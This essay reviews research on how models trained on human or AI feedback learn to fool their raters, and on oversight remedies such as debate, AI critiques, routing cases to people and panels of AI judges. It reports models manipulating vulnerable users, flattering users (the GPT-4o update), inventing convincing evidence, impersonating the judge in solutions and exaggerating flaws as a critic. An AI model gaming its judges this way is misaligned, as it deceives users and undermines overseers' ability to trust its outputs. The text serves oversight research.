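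Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained on a group of users of whom 2% were easily influenced did no worse than the original. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on such tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful chats before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

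Language models played the users in the simulation, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would approve. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so users had no time to regret a decision and change their rating. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find a small group of vulnerable users if their ratings reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users rate that way.

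Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate an answer. It can then gain only from weaknesses common among raters. Williams and colleagues mention an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves and so reveal something about who they are, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

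For the passages, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that students usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' errors before and after | Wrong outputs approved before and after |
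|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy hardly changed. Its wrong answers about passages became more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so students relied more on running their own tests, which the programs passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort doesn't explain their extra errors.

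These figures should be treated with caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users. Since the bugs affected the training, the raters may really have approved those wrong outputs, but it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce outputs like them.

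### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from a commercial product is less controlled but comes from a very large number of real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with several other changes. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't publish how much each change contributed. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had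 focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. Users who enjoyed flattery could therefore have pushed the model towards it during training and then approved of the result in the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it.

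These users may have been careful and honest. A person who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up is truthfully reporting that they liked it. OpenAI treated such reports as evidence that the reply was good, but people can like a reply that isn't good.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention the model singling out any group of users. It does say that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could give a chatbot the kind of information that the model in the simulation used to recognise easily influenced people.

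### Judge hacking with AI judges

Researchers can follow judge hacking step by step when the judge is an AI model, because they can query it as often as they like. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small language models on school maths problems. An AI judge that stayed the same throughout training assessed each solution without access to the right answer. The reward depended on the judge's confidence that the solution was correct.

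The table shows the smaller of the two models with five of its judges. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
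| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

The judges stayed the same, but the wrong answers they saw became more convincing. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

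Across 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The judges did not always cause this lack of progress, because when Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5 points but the smaller one made no detectable gain. The smaller model's accuracy was still about 32% after 150 steps of this training, so the large falls in the table probably come from the judges' mistakes.

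Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end (correlation −0.69). Within each model family, larger judges also accepted fewer. But size alone is a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

It is less clear what determines how quickly hacking begins. It might depend on the judge's ability, or on its lead over the model it judges. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the second explanation, and in both the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, which is evidence against it. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and the two were about equally good at the maths, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a more capable model.

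### Adding an opponent during training

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths. The judge was a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the trained model soon overtook. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

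In the debate version, the model solves a problem as Alice, then criticises the solution as Bob. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles, but the developer would use only Alice's solutions.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
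|---|---|
| AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between an AI judge and the right answers, which is about 2 percentage points. Bob's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Accuracy stayed close to its highest level with Bob, but without Bob it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than training that has to stop at the right moment.

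Without an opponent, Alice learned crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These tricks largely disappeared in debate.

But Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The main experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. A prompt telling Bob to confirm correct solutions didn't prevent this. Bob often confirmed them early in training, but Bob was rewarded when Alice lost, so the concessions became rare. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think judge hacking is probably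 the normal result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. But a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Training an honest critic is also difficult. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob improved only slowly, although separate training showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

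Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. The first was to ask the judge which of two solutions was better, the usual form of human feedback. In a preliminary test, the model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than ratings of single solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The second, breaking solutions into short numbered steps, also lowered accuracy.

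The experiments suggest why models can learn to fool a judge faster than they learn to solve the problems. A trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on others, while a mathematical method may apply to only a few. In line with this, models trained with an AI judge were almost as good at winning approval on new problems as on practised ones, while the model rewarded for right answers did noticeably worse on new problems.

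### When a critic helps the judge

An opponent helps little if the judge can't use what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model solved problems and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. The study involved no training, so it measured the quality of the reward but not what a model would learn from it.

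Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no significant difference. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. One of these judges checked solutions itself in 67–82% of its reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

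Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Training exploits wrong approvals, so reducing them is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the gain from a single critique.

Google DeepMind's results differ on that last point. When its researchers weakened the judge by removing its ability to reason before answering, hacking began sooner, and letting Alice reply to Bob offset much of this effect. An extra round might matter once training has produced misleading solutions, even if it rarely changes the verdict on ordinary ones.

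The two conditions are a hypothesis, because they are based on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal with added maths problems, gives one condition for debate to help, which is that the judge must be above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that human judges face such a threshold too.

### What carries over to people

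The example with 1,000 answers works the same way whether the rater is a person or a program. The results for AI judges also apply fairly directly to a reward model that stays fixed while another model learns from it. Human raters may notice a trick and warn each other, but a fixed reward model will keep giving it high scores until someone retrains it.

The rates and particular tricks probably don't carry over to human supervisors. Few people would mistake a comment in Alice's solution for the judge's own opinion. Long answers and a confident tone are more worrying, since raters often favour both. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that their judge and their model had similar designs and training, and that people supervising a far more capable AI might fail in different ways.

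A critic is useful only if it is competent enough to find errors that the human judge would miss, and the judge makes the effort to check what it points out. No one has yet trained a model through debate with human judges for long enough to measure how much it learns to exploit them.

Google DeepMind expects AI judges to do most of the judging in future training, partly because a single task may produce millions of tokens (fragments of words) for someone to read. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Auditors would need to sample the trained model's output after each round of training. They would also need more time or better information than the judge had, or they might approve the same mistakes.

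## Helping raters with AI, or replacing them

AI can write critiques for human supervisors to read, take over the cases it judges better than they do, or do all the judging itself.

### AI critiques for raters

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether a language model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of long passages. People listed each summary's flaws, either alone or with up to eight critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden deliberately, which people found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. People also listed about 50% more flaws overall with critiques, and the summary writers considered about the same share of them valid (71% with critiques, 73% without). People took most of these flaws straight from the model and edited only 15% of the critiques they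 used, so the model may have replaced some of their own searching.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors who also supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program but found far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. The researchers blamed short reviews most, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge and then the difficulty of the bugs, so lack of effort seems to have mattered more than lack of competence.

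CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem.

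Critiques partly make up for a rater's lack of competence or effort, because confirming a bug takes less knowledge and time than finding it. They don't help with dishonesty or bad motives, since a hostile rater can ignore a correct critique. They can also add systematic errors, as when the assistant in the earlier example left security flaws out of its reports. McAleese and colleagues warn that such consistent biases could make training worse, but they didn't test this by training a model on the assisted ratings.

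### Which kinds of help avoid over-reliance

A rater can trust an AI assistant too much, following it when it is wrong, or too little, ignoring it when it is right. Bridgers (2024) described both problems in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work on fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

The raters decided whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The table covers 280 sentences on which the assistant stated low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

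| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing evidence without the AI's conclusion was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly raised average accuracy. With nine forms tested, there was up to a 19% chance that at least one would look this good by luck. But a follow-up with 264 people also found high accuracy with this help, though some of them had practised in earlier rounds.

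Raters later stopped needing the help as they gained practice. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, their average accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the assistant still helps, especially if the raters are improving.

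### Sending each case to the better judge

People and AI can do better together than either does alone if they find different cases difficult.

| Who judges | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| A person | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| AI for routine cases, a person for unusual ones | 95% | 75% | 91% |

The developer needs a way to recognise the unusual cases in advance. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. People judged the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower.

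On all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of raters 80.6%. Dividing the sentences between the AI and the raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when raters saw the quoted evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

This arrangement helps with raters' limited competence, and it saves effort because people judge only 15% of the sentences. It doesn't make raters more honest. A hostile rater would see fewer cases, but they would be the ones where the AI's verdicts are least reliable as a check on the rater's answers.

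The new danger is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. An AI that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs has a confidence of 100%. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about 236 sentences and kept about 125 of them, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. A developer could find some of these by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

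Dividing the cases between people and AI stops helping once the AI becomes better than people at judging the cases left to them, as in the earlier example of a person who copies a model's answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Checks with known error rates

A person may also be able to check an AI's claim without being able to judge the whole argument for it. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one by answering its questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a human checker who makes mistakes. The person asks the AI for details, checks them, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The guarantee depends on two numbers:

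- q, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim;
- c, the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person performs wrongly. The chance that it survives one check is then

1 − c(1 − q)

and the chance that it survives several is the product of these figures. The person accepts the claim once the product falls below a limit that they set beforehand.

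The structure of a task can determine q. For example, if an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices, a standard random test of the result misses an error at most half the time, so q is 0.5. The table shows the results for two values of c, assuming the AI always answers adequately.

| Checks | False claim survives (c = 90%) | True claim survives (c = 90%) | False claim survives (c = 99%) | True claim survives (c = 99%) |
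|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 55% | at least 90% | at most 51% | at least 99% |
| 5 | at most 5% | at least 59% | at most 3% | at least 95% |
| 10 | at most 0.3% | at least 35% | at most 0.1% | at least 90% |

Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Small checks are therefore worthwhile only if people can perform them very reliably.

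The checks must also have a reasonable chance of exposing an error. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and a person checks one at random each time. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a correct check finds the error 1% of the time. If the person checks correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, so it would be quicker to check each requirement once.

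The multiplication requires c and q to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever has happened before and however the AI answers, but the checks don't have to be independent. If one person performs all the checks, an average over many people doesn't meet the condition on c and q.

Suppose q is 0.5 and the developer draws one person to do ten checks from the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors, who perform 73% of checks correctly on average. Applying this average to every check suggests that a false claim survives all ten about 1% of the time. The real figure could be 11%, because there is a 10% chance that the person is hostile and would pass the claim every time. More checks by the same person cannot bring the figure below 10%.

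Drawing a new person for each check solves this problem, because each check then has a 73% chance of being correct. But a true claim is guaranteed only a 4% chance of surviving ten checks. A better design would have 11 people vote on each check, which makes it correct about 95% of the time. After five such checks, which require 55 human judgments, a false claim has at most a 4% chance of surviving and a true one has at least a 77% chance.

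The method gives small tasks to people who couldn't judge the whole claim, and it doesn't assume that the AI is honest. But nobody has measured c. Zhang and colleagues assume values for it in their examples, and their experiments used AI models in both roles. The AI checkers chose their own questions instead of following prescribed checks. On a set of very hard exam questions, one checker accepted 32% of the false initial answers and only 25% of the true ones, so questioning alone doesn't guarantee a useful verdict.

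### Why AI judges share mistakes

If AI judges do all the rating, no rater gets tired, guesses to earn money faster or tries to sabotage the model. On many tasks the AI is also more competent than the available raters. The main new risk is that the judges may all make the same mistake. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can all pick up a mistake that is common in it. Goel and colleagues argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that similarity between capable models weakens their oversight of one another.

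Several papers from 2026 measure how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, it is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. All nine judges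 gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 29 of those.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations that most people didn't share. Kohli counted the answer that most of 100 people had chosen as correct, and people disagreed on many of the questions. But the panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges in a separate test on comparisons of answers, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

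Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed did not eliminate shared errors.

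### Combining scores when a judge fails

An AI judge can also fail on its own, for example by giving every answer top marks or by replying in a format that the software can't read. To limit the damage, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, propose combining a panel's scores by taking their geometric median instead of their average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores.

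Suppose three judges score an answer for helpfulness and correctness. The first gives it 4 and 4, the second gives it 4 and 3, and the software records 0 and 0 for the third because it can't read that judge's reply. The average is 2.7 for helpfulness and 2.3 for correctness, although both working judges liked the answer. The geometric median is 4 and 3, but it drops to 0 and 0 if two of the three replies are unreadable. If judges fail independently, two or more fail together 2.8% of the time when each has a 10% failure rate, and 22% of the time when each has a 30% failure rate.

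Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median by replacing 30% of the scores with random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks. For a panel of three small models, the typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the average. The advantage was small when they replaced scores with zeros instead. When they replaced no scores, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the average's.

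These artificial failures affected each judge separately. Like a majority vote, the method can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. In the same study, the judges' scores had average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, and three judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. RoPoLL therefore helps when a judge occasionally fails, but much less when judges share tendencies learned from similar data.

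### Who instructs and checks the AI judge

Replacing raters with AI doesn't remove people from supervision, and one can argue that it only moves the original problem to fewer of them:

1. Someone writes the instructions that tell the AI judge what a good answer is.
2. Someone decides whether the judge is reliable enough to use, usually by comparing its verdicts with human ones.
3. These people can lack competence, effort or honesty, or want to steer the model, just as raters can.
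4. Their mistakes affect every verdict, and adding more AI judges doesn't help if they all follow the same instructions.

Current practice supports the first two steps. All the judges in the RoPoLL experiments used the same scoring guide. Jain and colleagues note that developers still use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them. They add that people are right by definition about their own preferences, which an AI can only predict. Since values change, developers will have to keep asking people about them.

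The fourth step matters most, as it does with rating guidelines for people. If one person from the example population writes the instructions, there is a 10% chance that a hostile person controls every verdict.

The reply is that a problem confined to a few people is easier to manage. A developer can't closely supervise millions of quick ratings, but can give a few people weeks to write the instructions and let outsiders read them. If three people from the example population must approve the instructions, the chance that none of them is careful is 2.7%. The developer can also run the same judge with differently worded instructions and see which verdicts change.

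I think this reply is convincing for effort and fairly convincing for honesty, because others can inspect a written text much more easily than a rater's intentions. It is weaker for competence. Suppose an AI judge makes a serious mistake on 1% of cases. An audit of 300 random cases has a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. If auditors recognise 30% of the mistakes they see, the chance of finding any falls to 59%. If no auditor can recognise the mistakes, the audit will find none, however many cases it covers.
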